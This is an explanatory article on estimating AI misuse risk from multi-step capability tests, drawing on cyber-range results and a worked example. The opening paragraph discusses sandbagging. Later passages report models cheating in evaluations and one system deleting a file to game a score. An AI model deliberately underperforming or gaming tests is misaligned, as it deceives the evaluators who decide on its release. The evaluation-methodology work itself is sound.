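A model that recognised a test and performed badly on purpose, which is often called *sandbagging*, would be harder to deal with, because extra computing budget might not help. If the assessor accepts any single failure, the model could look harmless on a ten-step threat by failing only one test. On a threat with ten alternative routes, it would have to underperform on every route that it could really complete.

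### Retesting and stricter limits

The remedy that needs the least extra testing is to retest the step that decides the verdict. If a capable model has a 10% chance of failing a test by accident, it has a 1% chance of failing twice, provided the errors are independent. Retesting every failed step in the ten-step example cuts the chance of false reassurance from 65% to about 10%. If half of each test's 10% failure chance comes from a fault that also affects the retest, the chance of false reassurance falls only to 42%. Testers should therefore change something for the retest, such as the software around the model, the budget or the people running it. They should also look at how the model failed, since running out of tokens or refusing means something different from trying a hopeless method.

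The new score should usually replace the old one rather than be averaged with it. The lowest of the ten scores averages 42 because the assessor selected it for being low, while the retest averages 50 because it wasn't selected for its result. Averaging the two gives 46, which keeps half of the bias. Retesting also gives a model that lacks an ability a second chance to pass by luck, which raises a 5% false-positive rate to almost 10% for that step.

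Another remedy is for the assessor to name the likely bottleneck before seeing any results, and to let only a failure at that step rule the threat out. This reduces the chance of false reassurance from 65% to 10%. The FDA asks drug companies to specify their endpoints and analyses in advance for similar reasons. Rubin would allow an assessor to report a conclusion about a single ability at that test's own error rate, even after running many other tests. But a conclusion about the whole threat based on whichever test failed is a claim about all ten, and by his own classification it has the higher, combined error rate.

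If any one test can decide the result, each test has to meet a stricter standard. The simplest method, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests, and it holds whether or not the errors are independent. To keep the chance of false reassurance at 10% over ten steps, each test may wrongly fail a capable model only 1% of the time. When every test has to be positive, the error rate to divide is the chance of missing a real ability. To detect 80% of capable models with five tests that must all be positive, the assessor can allow each test a 4% chance of a miss, which means 96% power. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024) make this distinction for experiments at Spotify in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, and note that the usual corrections are typically wrong unless they match the decision rule.

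That much power may not be feasible. Rubin mentions the option of accepting weaker evidence on each test. The FDA rejects this option for drugs because it wants convincing evidence of every effect it requires. The case for it is stronger when the aim is to detect a threat, since missing one may be far worse than a false alarm. By Berger's argument, if each test has at most a 20% chance of a false positive, so does the overall finding that the model can do every step. However, Gekker and colleagues warn that overly strict evaluations restrict useful models and may make the tests less credible when a real danger appears.

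Assessors can apply the same standards by putting confidence limits around the scores:

- To rule in a conjunctive threat, the lower limit for every step must be above the threshold.
- To rule in a disjunctive threat, the corrected lower limit for at least one route must be above it.
- To rule out a conjunctive threat, the corrected upper limit for at least one step must be below it.
- To rule out a disjunctive threat, the upper limit for every route must be below it.

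For the ten abilities at 50, an ordinary one-sided 95% limit is 8.2 points above each score. For the lowest score, that limit falls below the true level 40% of the time. The Bonferroni correction raises the limit to 12.9 points above the score. A lowest score of 42 is then compatible with a true level of almost 55, so an assessor whose threshold is 50 can't rule the threat out.

*Interpretable subgroup identification across survival and generalized-linear outcomes* (2026) shows that uncorrected limits can fail often in a related problem, finding the group of patients that a treatment seems to harm most. Limits that should have held 95% of the time held between 14% and 89% of the time, and did worst when the sample was small and there was no real harm to find. Corrected limits held between 83% and 97% of the time.

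### Shrinking scores towards a common estimate

*Shrinkage* moves each score towards the average, on the grounds that an extreme score is probably extreme partly by luck. If the true levels follow a bell curve, the standard formula, which appears in a different form in Purdue University's *Hypothesis Testing*, is:

**adjusted score = average + w × (score − average)**

**w = true variance ÷ (true variance + error variance)**

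If the true levels are all equal, w is 0 and every score moves to the average, which is correct for the ten abilities at 50. If the true levels vary as much as the errors do, w is 0.5 and a score of 40 becomes 45. Hong and colleagues used a similar idea in the pooled model they fitted to their laboratory tasks.

Shrinkage still gives a biased estimate of the minimum. Suppose the ten true levels vary around 50 with a standard deviation of 5, and the errors have the same standard deviation. The lowest true level then averages 42.3. The lowest raw score averages 39.1, which is too low, but after shrinkage it averages 44.6, which is too high. The adjusted figure is correct on average for the ability that got the lowest score, but that ability is not always the model's weakest.

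A more serious objection is that a real bottleneck may be nothing like the other steps. If the power-company scores are 90, 80, 70 and 10 out of 100, and the errors have a standard deviation of 5, nearly all of the variation is real and the 10 becomes only 11. If the standard deviation is 20, the same method raises the 10 to 26. That adjustment assumes that shutting down industrial equipment takes the same sort of ability as finding flaws and writing code, so that strength in those makes strength in the last step more plausible. If there is good reason to think the last step needs separate expertise, the assessor should leave its score out of the pool and retest that step. Shrinkage is safer among similar abilities, such as exploiting several kinds of software flaw.

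Shrinkage also has opposite effects on the two kinds of threat. Raising the lowest score makes a chain of steps look easier to complete, so a mistake usually leads to unnecessary caution. If the same four scores are for different ways of stealing a file, shrinkage with the noisier tests lowers the best route's score from 90 to about 82. If the 90 was accurate, the adjustment makes the theft look harder than it is.

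## Deciding when one weak or one strong result settles the matter

How much one score can settle depends on the structure of the threat. Under the Fréchet limits, a threat that needs every step is no more likely to succeed than its weakest step, while a threat that needs only one route is at least as likely to succeed as its strongest route.

| What the score is for | A low score of 0.1 | A high score of 0.9 |
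|---|---|---|
| A step that the threat needs | The threat is at most 0.1 | The threat is anywhere from 0 to 0.9 |
| One complete route among several | The threat is anywhere from 0.1 to 1 | The threat is at least 0.9 |

A low score on one step can also settle the assessment of a threat with many routes, if every route includes that step. For example, the con artist's 0.2 for reaching the safe limited all her routes.

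Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) use a looser version of this argument in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, which sketches how a developer could argue that a model is too weak at hacking to be dangerous. They suggest testing at least the easiest ways of causing harm, because a model that can't manage those is unlikely to manage harder ones. This works only if the same things are hard for AI and for people. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, describes their abilities as uneven compared with human ones (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*), so a model could fail at an attack that people find easy and succeed at one that would challenge an expert.

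### What one failure shows

The ceiling depends on the chance that the model has the ability, which is not the same as its test score. Suppose that before seeing any results, an assessor puts the chance that a model can do a necessary step at 0.5 (the *prior*). Suppose also that models without the ability fail the test 95% of the time, and models with it fail 10% of the time by accident.

Out of 1,000 such models, 500 have the ability, and 50 of those fail the test. Of the 500 without the ability, 475 fail. So the chance that a model that fails has the ability is 50 ÷ 525, or about 0.10. If the test is poor and capable models fail it 40% of the time, the chance rises to 200 ÷ 675, or about 0.30.

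The general rule is easiest to write with *odds*, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't:

**odds after the result = odds before × (chance of the result if capable ÷ chance of the result if incapable)**

The fraction in brackets is the *likelihood ratio*. By the medical standard in *The accuracy of diagnostic ultrasound imaging for musculoskeletal soft tissue pathology*, a ratio below 0.1 is strong evidence against a diagnosis and one above 10 is strong evidence for it. Failing the good test has a ratio of 0.105, just above the 0.1 threshold, while failing the poor one has a ratio of 0.42, well above it.

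The prior matters as much as the test. The last column assumes that incapable models pass the good test 5% of the time:

| Prior | After failing the good test | After failing the poor test | After passing the good test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.79 | 0.99 |

Clinicians use the mnemonic SNOUT for the idea that a negative result on a sensitive test rules a disease out. Baeyens, Serrien and colleagues object in *Questioning the “SPIN and SNOUT” rule in clinical testing* (2019) that a test's sensitivity, the share of real cases it detects, doesn't give the chance that a patient with a negative result is healthy. The good test here has a sensitivity of 90%. But if the assessor was already 90% sure that the model had the ability, perhaps because it had passed several similar tests, the chance that it has the ability is still close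 to 50% after a failure.

To find out whether capable models fail 10% or 40% of the time, testers need a *positive control*, a model already known to have the ability. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that nobody can weigh a negative result without one. According to Kaur, AI laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests detect the ability. For the newest abilities there may be no reference model, but testers could give human experts the same task and software, which would at least show that the task is possible.

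A high success rate against unsafe models doesn't show that a test is useful, because the success rate against safe models matters too. In one of Kaur's examples, testers playing the attacker get harmful output from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed attempt then cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. If the testers instead succeed against 85% of safe models, five failed attempts cut those odds by less than a factor of eight.

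A failure is least informative when even a capable model rarely succeeds. Kaur calculates that a model that produces harmful output once in 1,000 prompts has a 59% chance of producing none in 520 prompts, the size of a widely used test set. For a model that does so once in 100 prompts, the chance is 0.5%. An attacker who can make 10,000 attempts at a one-in-1,000 task, and can tell which ones worked, should expect about ten successes.

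### Substitutes raise the ceiling

Suppose there is also a 0.3 chance that the attacker has a substitute for the model, independent of whether the model has the ability. The step is then available with probability 1 − 0.90 × 0.70 = 0.37 after a failure on the good test, and 1 − 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.51 after a failure on the poor one.

No test of the model can bring this ceiling below 0.30. An assessor with a figure of 0.51 could lower it to 0.37 with a better test, or to 0.30 with evidence that the attacker has no substitute.

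If the substitute is another company's model of similar strength, the two chances aren't independent, because the first model's failure is some evidence that the second would fail too. However the two chances are related, the ceiling can't exceed their sum, which is about 0.40 with the good test.

### When a failure is enough

One failure can rule a threat out if:

- the attacker needs the step;
- the attacker has no substitute for it;
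- the test would probably have revealed the ability;
- the model fell well short of the level that the attacker needs;
- it will stay short for as long as the decision lasts.

The first two conditions are claims about the threat, and they are easy to assume without noticing. Goemans and colleagues describe two sets of tasks, one for finding software flaws and one for exploiting them. They consider the tasks adequate if failing either set implies that the threat is of no concern. This implication holds only if the attacker needs the model for both steps. An attacker who uses an already published flaw doesn't need to find one, so only a failure at exploitation would count as evidence against that threat.

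Goemans and colleagues also warn that commercial pressure may encourage evaluators to choose tasks that the model does badly on, and they suggest asking outsiders to validate the choice. The danger is particularly great when one failure is enough to clear the model, because evaluators would need only one such task.

For the third condition, it helps to see how the score changes as testers put in more effort. McFadyen and colleagues treat a model's results as levelling off if, at the current rate, ten times the computing budget would add less than one percentage point. On a simulated network attack with 32 milestones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off early, and the researchers think the model had probably reached the limit of its ability. A low score that is still rising when the budget runs out is much weaker evidence of such a limit. Even when a score levels off, the cause may be the software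 around the model.

*Safety Cases* (2024) sets out a standard form for arguments that a model is too weak to be dangerous. It requires the model to fail the test tasks even after *fine-tuning*, which is extra training aimed at those tasks. Goemans and colleagues would match the amount of fine-tuning to the attacker. Light fine-tuning may be enough if the worry is amateurs, but a government may have private fine-tuning data that the testers lack.

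Gekker and colleagues say that a single evaluation, even a good one, rarely supports a meaningful conclusion, and they recommend overlapping tests so that one unlucky failure doesn't decide the matter. Their advice still allows one step to settle the verdict, as long as the evidence about that step comes from more than one test.

### How far from the limit, and for how long

In November 2025, METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for two threats: AI speeding up AI research more than tenfold, and AI surviving and spreading without human help. Its main measure was the *time horizon*, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The model's time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

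METR then looked for reasons the figure might be too low. Removing seven faulty tasks raised it to 3 hours 28 minutes. Also counting the runs in which the model had cheated raised it to about 5 hours 15 minutes. Increasing the computing budget beyond 5 million tokens made only a modest difference. To check that the tests could register a stronger model, METR combined the best result any model had achieved on each task, which gave about 10 hours.

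The assessment also had to cover future models, so METR projected the trend in OpenAI's models forward. Allowing for the company having similar models internally 60 days before release, it estimated a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. It judged that even 20 hours would be too little for either threat. The result is persuasive because the margin is large and none of the corrections came close to using it up. But METR said it could not rule out a sudden break in the trend, and it relied on unverified assurances from OpenAI.

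An assessor can estimate how long such a margin will last:

**time left = doubling time × log₂(limit ÷ present level)**

A time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes must double 2.9 times to reach 20 hours. That takes about 20 months if it doubles every seven months and just under 12 if it doubles every four. METR compared its result with both rates. At twice the faster rate, the margin would last less than six months. A speed-up of that size is realistic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports an estimate that by October 2026 Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

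Another developer's model can use up the margin first. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours in March 2026, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The projection covered only OpenAI's models, so this result doesn't refute it. But if an attacker can use either company's model, a failure by one does little to rule out the threat.

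A test can also stop being reliable as models improve. In May 2026, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. So the same tests that put GPT-5.1-Codex-Max far below 20 hours can't show that a much stronger model is below 20 hours.

Developers can't test continuously, so they need to leave a margin for progress between tests. Shah and colleagues describe setting this margin as either a number of months or an increase in *effective compute*, which is training computation adjusted for better methods. The developer then sets the pass mark so that a model scoring below it is at least that far from the dangerous level.

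### When a success is enough

Suppose the assessor assigns a prior probability of 0.1 that a complete route is open, and the test is positive for 90% of open routes and 5% of closed ones. Out of 1,000 routes, 100 would be open and 90 of those would test positive, while 45 of the 900 closed routes would also test positive. The probability that a route is open after it tests positive is therefore 90 ÷ 135, or 0.67.

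If any one route is enough, the threat is now at least 0.67, even if the model fails on every other route. Those failures matter only if they cast doubt on the success. For example, if the model succeeded at a hard task but failed several easier ones that need the same skill, the testers should check how it succeeded.

A strong result sometimes comes from a trick. Gekker and colleagues mention a debugging test that scored an AI system on whether its output matched a file. The system deleted the file, output nothing and got a nearly perfect score. If the errors in a repeat test are independent of those in the first, a second success raises the probability that the system has the capability from 0.67 to 0.97.

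A more common mistake is to treat success at one step as success at the whole route. Suppose the 0.67 is for finding a flaw in the power company's software. It is then only an upper limit on the attack's chance of working, and the last step still lowers that limit to 0.1. The mistake is easy to make when people expected the step to be the hardest one. Gekker and colleagues recommend concentrating tests on bottlenecks, and it is important when a model gets past one. But this opens the route only if the attacker can already do every other step.

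An assessor can calculate how much the rest of the route matters. Suppose the attacker has a 0.67 chance of succeeding at the bottleneck. If the chance of completing all the other steps is 0.9, the lower Fréchet bound on the chance of completing the whole route is 0.67 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.57. If the chance of completing the other steps is only 0.3, the lower bound is zero.

The test conditions also have to resemble a real attack. METR notes that earlier models could solve many hour-long programming tasks and yet made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. It therefore treats its test results as rough upper limits on what a model can do in the real world. When models do worse in the real world than on tests, a failed test is stronger evidence for ruling a threat out, and a passed test is weaker evidence for ruling it in. For example, a success on a practice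 network with no defenders shows that the route is open against undefended networks, which may not include the targets that matter.

### Unequal costs of error

Whether a ceiling of 0.10 is low enough depends on the consequences of a mistake. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts malaria, which doctors may treat even when it isn't very probable because it can kill quickly, with cancer, where they want to be nearly certain of the diagnosis before they start chemotherapy. In the standard medical model, described in *The threshold model revisited*, a doctor should treat when the probability of disease is above the point at which treating and not treating have equal expected value.

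For an AI threat, the equivalent choice is whether to take precautions, such as delaying release. If missing a real threat costs L times as much as taking needless precautions, then:

**act if the chance of the threat is above 1 ÷ (1 + L)**

The table shows whether a failed test is enough to justify releasing the model without precautions.

| Cost of a missed threat (L) | Act above | Good test: ceiling 0.10 | Poor test: ceiling 0.30 | Good test, possible substitute: ceiling 0.37 | Poor test, possible substitute: ceiling 0.51 |
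|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.50 | Enough | Enough | Enough | Not enough |
| 4 times | 0.20 | Enough | Not enough | Not enough | Not enough |
| 100 times | 0.01 | Not enough | Not enough | Not enough | Not enough |

"Not enough" doesn't mean that the threat is real. These figures are ceilings, so another step may still bring the chance below the threshold.

Kaur also uses the example of a regulator who considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. If the odds that a release is unsafe start out even, the regulator needs evidence that cuts them a hundredfold, which would take three independent failures on the good test or six on the poor one. Kaur would count an expert's hundred attempts, each building on the last, as a single trial, and would require a fresh start with a different operator or random seed for the next independent trial.

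Because missing a threat would be so much worse than taking unnecessary precautions, a model's success on a test adds little to the decision. A route with a prior probability of 0.1 is already at ten times the threshold, so precautions are justified before anyone runs a test.

If missing a threat would do more harm than delaying a safe model, that is a good reason to lower the threshold for action, but not to raise the reported probability. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* treats how bad each outcome would be as a separate input to the decision. Suppose an assessor believes the chance is 0.10 but reports 0.30 to be safe. An official with a threshold of 0.20 will then delay the model needlessly, because the assessor has counted the harm of a missed threat again after the official allowed for it in the threshold.

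Padding also compounds along a chain. If an assessor raises the estimate for each of four independent steps from 0.5 to 0.7, the product rises from 0.06 to 0.24, and nobody who sees only the final figure can tell how much of it is caution. The padded figure is also useless for other purposes, such as deciding which of several threats most needs further testing.

Building some caution into the numbers is legitimate. Goemans and colleagues recommend conservative capability thresholds in case the testers have missed something, though they leave the acceptable level of risk to a separate judgement that weighs the model's benefits. METR's worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes is also deliberately pessimistic. Both allow for uncertainty about what models can do, not for the consequences of being wrong. METR published its central estimate alongside the worst case so that readers could see the difference.

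The probability that an attack succeeds and the harm it causes can be hard to separate when both depend on the same thing. An attacker skilled enough to get past the hardest step may also do more harm afterwards, so multiplying the average chance of success by the average harm would understate the expected harm. As with linked steps, the assessor can avoid this by multiplying the two for each type of attacker before averaging.

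## Testing the whole chain instead of combining its parts

A *whole-chain test* requires a model to complete every step of a route in one attempt, and testers measure how often it succeeds. That rate reflects how the steps depend on each other, so testers don't have to choose between the minimum and the product. For the power company, testers would build a copy of its network and see whether the model could get in and shut down the equipment.

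The rate applies only to the network that the testers built, and a realistic one can take months to build. A test of the model alone also leaves out the attacker's own skills. If the model always stops at step 20, the test counts every attempt as a failure, even though someone who could do step 20 unaided might finish the attack with the model's help. (In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues people did the work, so their skills counted.)

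### A 32-step attack on a simulated company

AISI tests models on simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and a planned route of 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first full completions. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of its 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

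In May, AISI reported that a later version of Mythos Preview had finished 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished 3 of 10 on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial systems. No model had completed that range before.

Mythos Preview did better on separate tasks. It solved the six longest hacking tasks in AISI's collection on every attempt, even under the tight token limit that held GPT-5.5 back on one of them. But completing a long chain requires near-perfect reliability at each step. If 32 independent steps each have a 95% chance of success, the whole chain has a 19% chance. Raising that to 60% would require more than 98% at every step. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol showed a similar gap. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, it solved all 22 medium and hard separate challenges at least once, but only 7 of 11 long scenarios.

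Separate tests can also underestimate a model. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It failed to write an exploit of the most serious kind for any of 41 known browser flaws, while the strongest models did so for 20 on average (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026). An assessor who treated that skill as a necessary step would have concluded that Kimi K3 couldn't complete the network attack. But it finished "The Last Ones" once in ten attempts, so at least one way through the range doesn't depend on that skill.

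*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of figure for a mid-level criminal group. Multiplying estimates for each stage of an attack gives a success rate of about 0.08, while the later Mythos version succeeded on the range at a rate of 0.6. Neither is a good estimate for real companies, because the stage estimates come from a different attack, ransomware against smaller firms, and nobody was defending the range. Anterola and colleagues based their harm totals on the range results, so their choice of evidence made a large difference to those totals.

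Whole-chain tests are also poor at showing why a model failed. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, matched Opus 4.6 on separate tasks but kept pace with it on the range only as far as step 11. AISI couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. The first Mythos version failed on "Cooling Tower" because it got stuck in the ordinary office network, so its failure is not evidence that it was bad at attacking industrial systems. An assessor should treat steps a model never reached as untested.

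### Average progress and full completion

The first Mythos version averaged 22 steps over ten attempts, but this average does not describe a typical attempt. Three attempts completed the takeover and account for 96 of the 220 total steps. The other seven averaged 124 ÷ 7 = 17.7 steps, which is little more than halfway through the chain and not much more than Opus 4.6.

Models with similar averages can also differ in whether they ever finish. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps and finished once, while Opus 4.6 averaged 16 and never finished. The completion rate is the relevant figure when an attacker's goal is at the end of the chain. Average progress is more useful for comparing models that never finish, since their completion rates are all zero.

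### How much ten attempts can establish

With so few attempts, the true completion rate could be far from the observed one. This table gives exact 95% confidence intervals for results on "The Last Ones":

| Model | Attempts finished | True rates compatible with the result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 0.3–45% |
| GPT-5.5, first report | 2 of 10 | 3–56% |
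| Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |

Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) compared GPT-5.5's 2 completions in 10 attempts with Mythos Preview's 3 in 10, but a difference of one completion is almost no evidence of which model is better. AISI's May report gave GPT-5.5 3 in 10. Even the improvement between the two Mythos versions is uncertain. If both had the same true success rate, then with nine successes in 20 attempts, a gap of three or more would occur by chance 37% of the time. The later version's success on the second range makes a real improvement more plausible.

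Ruling out a threat takes many more attempts. If a model fails all n attempts, the upper 95% confidence limit on its completion rate is roughly 3 ÷ n, so showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 failures in a row. AISI puts the cost of a full-length attempt with Opus 4.6 at about $85, so 300 attempts would cost about $25,000. A large developer could easily afford that, but all 300 attempts would be on the same network, and testers need more ranges to learn about companies in general.

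AISI stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens, when Mythos Preview was still improving, so a larger budget would probably have produced more completions. But the ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, which made them easier than a well-run network. AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them.

### A range with no planned route

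AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) described Zero Energy, a harder range with stronger security and no planted route. "The Last Ones" tests whether a model can complete a chain laid out in advance. On Zero Energy, a model could succeed by any route, so the test covers both the OR and the AND parts of the tree, at least for that network.

GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra finished all 12 of its attempts and GPT-6 Astra finished all 11 that ran to the end. Twelve successes in 12 attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%, but they show that the model can do the task. AISI had spent five months on the range. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer", according to Anews' *OpenAI's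 GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026). AISI's researchers thought the result supported the view that both models meet OpenAI's Critical threshold.

The chain was shorter than AISI intended because a configuration error let the models start with access to internal systems. The test therefore shows little about whether the models could have broken in from outside, and AISI plans to test starting from outside and from inside separately. The missing step matters less if the attacker is an employee or can buy access from another criminal.

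According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the range had automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI responded to the intrusion. AISI also disabled the models' safeguards and did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or show that it can evade a capable security team. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026) adds that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The centre thinks it is possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided.

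### When the attacker can try again

A completion rate is the chance of success on one attempt, but an attacker may make many. If each attempt has a 0.3 chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97. Every step must still succeed within an attempt, but the attacker needs only one successful attempt.

This makes low success rates more worrying than they look. A model with a 5% chance of success per attempt will fail all ten attempts of a typical test 60% of the time, but an attacker who makes 50 attempts with it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

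Attackers do better still if they can keep their progress after a failure. Suppose a chain has four independent steps, each with a 50% chance of success. An attacker who makes ten attempts, starting from the beginning each time, has a 48% chance of finishing at least once. An attacker who can try each step up to ten times before moving on has a more than 99% chance of finishing.

Repetition helps much less if the same obstacle blocks every attempt. Suppose the model can always break into 30% of companies and never into the rest. Ten attempts on one randomly chosen company then have a 0.3 chance of success, the same as one attempt. Attacking ten randomly chosen companies once each has a 0.97 chance of at least one success. The 0.97 chance applies to a criminal who will extort money from any company, and the 0.3 chance applies to a spy who wants one company's files.

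Detection also limits repetition. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and d the chance that a failed attempt alerts the defenders and shuts the attacker out for good. An attacker who keeps trying until one or the other happens has this chance of success:

**chance of eventual success = p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × d)**

If an attacker has a 0.3 chance of success on each attempt (p) and can retry until shut out, the chance of eventual success is 0.81 if one failure in ten shuts the attacker out, 0.46 if half do, and 0.3 if every failure does. Good defenders may also interrupt attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, which lowers p. Tests on the ranges measured neither the lockouts nor the interruptions.

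Money is a weaker limit. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168, so ten would cost less than $1,700. Time may matter more, since GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and ten in succession would take almost 18 days. Repeated attempts face a serious obstacle when each one uses up something scarce, such as a secret software flaw that the victim will fix once they notice it. In general, another attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of success times the value of succeeding exceeds the value of the resources it uses plus the expected penalty for getting caught.

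### A trigger at the first full completion

Anterola and colleagues propose using "The Last Ones" to set a common minimum standard for AI companies. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once its model's completion rate was distinguishable from zero, meaning that the lower end of the exact confidence interval was above zero. The test would use a budget of 100 million tokens, fixed testing software and a number of attempts chosen in advance. They intend this to be the lowest of several triggers, with higher ones for finding software flaws independently and for breaking into well-protected networks. No trigger would by itself determine whether to release a model.

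The proposed threshold is zero because no model before 2026 had finished the range, so the first completion marks a real change, and because any other figure, such as 5%, would be harder to defend. A shared trigger would also treat similar models alike. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High under its own cyber threshold and added safeguards, while Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold for Mythos Preview to cross. The proposed rule would have triggered stronger safeguards for both models.

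The confidence interval fails to stop the verdict from depending on one lucky attempt, because the lower end of an exact interval is above zero after any completion. It is 0.25% after one success in ten and 0.0025% after one in a thousand, so the rule amounts to "at least one completion". One genuine completion does prove that the rate isn't zero. The greater danger is that the completion isn't genuine, since AISI has found models cheating in all its cyber evaluations. Reading the record of the successful attempt would protect against this better than the interval does.

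The rule gives too little weight to the number of attempts. A model with a true success rate of 5% would probably not set off the trigger in ten attempts, but probably would in 50. Choosing the number in advance stops a developer from quitting while the score is still zero, but the developer can still choose a small number. A common standard therefore needs to set the number of attempts, and somebody will have to justify that number just as they would have had to justify a threshold of 5%.

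The fixed budget has a similar weakness, as Anterola and colleagues recognise. They cite gains of up to 59% when testers raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off. A model that never finishes within the limit might finish if an attacker allowed it more tokens. The rule must also specify which version of a model it covers. Their summary of the evidence lists the earlier Mythos version's average of 22 steps beside the later version's 6 completions, as if they came from the same test.

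The proposal also quickly became less useful for the strongest models. Anterola and colleagues picked the range partly because models had not yet mastered it, but by August the strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps and the best of them finished 7 attempts in 10. The trigger can still flag models that are catching up, such as Kimi K3. But Moonshot AI planned to let anyone download that model, and a developer can't add safeguards to copies that other people already have, so such a model has to be tested before release. For the strongest models, Zero Energy would be a more informative trigger.

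The trigger can help show that a model poses a threat, but a model that doesn't set it off may still be dangerous. It might succeed by a different route, or help a person who can do the step it can't. To find out whether a model fails only because it can't do one step, testers could start some attempts partway along the chain or let a person take over at set points.

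## A full worked assessment with two routes

This example follows one threat from its scores to a written conclusion. The threat has no name, and all of its numbers are invented.

### The threat and its scores

The attacker is one person with some training, who has the model and can pay for ordinary services. They can cause the harm by Route A, which takes three steps, or by Route B, which takes two. The routes have no steps in common, and an attacker who fails at one can still try the other.

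| Step | Chance | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | The attacker can usually do this without the model |
| A2 | 0.6 | Experts' guess, because nobody has tested it |
| A3 | 0.1 | A long test with a generous computing budget |
| B1 | 0.7 | A trial of people working with the model |
| B2 | 0.5 | A short test of 12 tasks |

Each figure is the share of such attackers who would complete that step using the model and anything they can buy. The figures are not conditional on success at earlier steps.

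Officials consider a missed threat three times as bad as needless precautions, so they will act if the chance of harm is above 1 ÷ (1 + 3) = 0.25.

### What the careless rules give

The average of the five scores is 2.8 ÷ 5 = 0.56, the minimum is 0.1 and the maximum is 0.9. An assessor would clear the model using the minimum, but not using the average or the maximum.

The minimum comes from A3, which Route B doesn't require, and the maximum comes from A1, which does no harm by itself. The average happens to fall on the right side of the threshold, but it doesn't depend on which steps belong to the same route. Assigning the same five numbers to different steps would leave all three measures unchanged, yet the chance of harm could range from 0.28 (with 0.9 and 0.1 on Route B) to 0.64 (with 0.9 and 0.7 there), assuming independence.

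### Following the structure

If all the steps are independent, the calculation is:

- Route A works with probability 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.054.
- Route B works with probability 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35.
- Both routes fail with probability (1 − 0.054) × (1 − 0.35) = 0.946 × 0.65 = 0.615.
- At least one route works with probability 1 − 0.615 = 0.385.

Murray and colleagues use the same formulas in their risk models. The models also include a "CHOICE" gate for when the attacker can take only one route, for example because trying both would risk exposure. If the attacker could take only one route here, they would choose Route B and the answer would be 0.35.

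Without the assumption of independence, the Fréchet limits apply:

| | Lowest | Independent | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 0 | 0.054 | 0.1 |
| Route B | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| At least one route | 0.2 | 0.385 | 0.6 |

Route B's lower limit is 0.7 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.2. The same calculation for Route A gives a negative number, so its lower limit is 0. Each route's upper limit is the chance of its least likely step, which is 0.1 for Route A and 0.5 for Route B. The chance of succeeding by at least one route is lowest, at 0.2, if Route B is at its lower limit and everyone who succeeds by Route A could also succeed by Route B. It is highest, at 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6, if both routes are at their upper limits and nobody could succeed by both.

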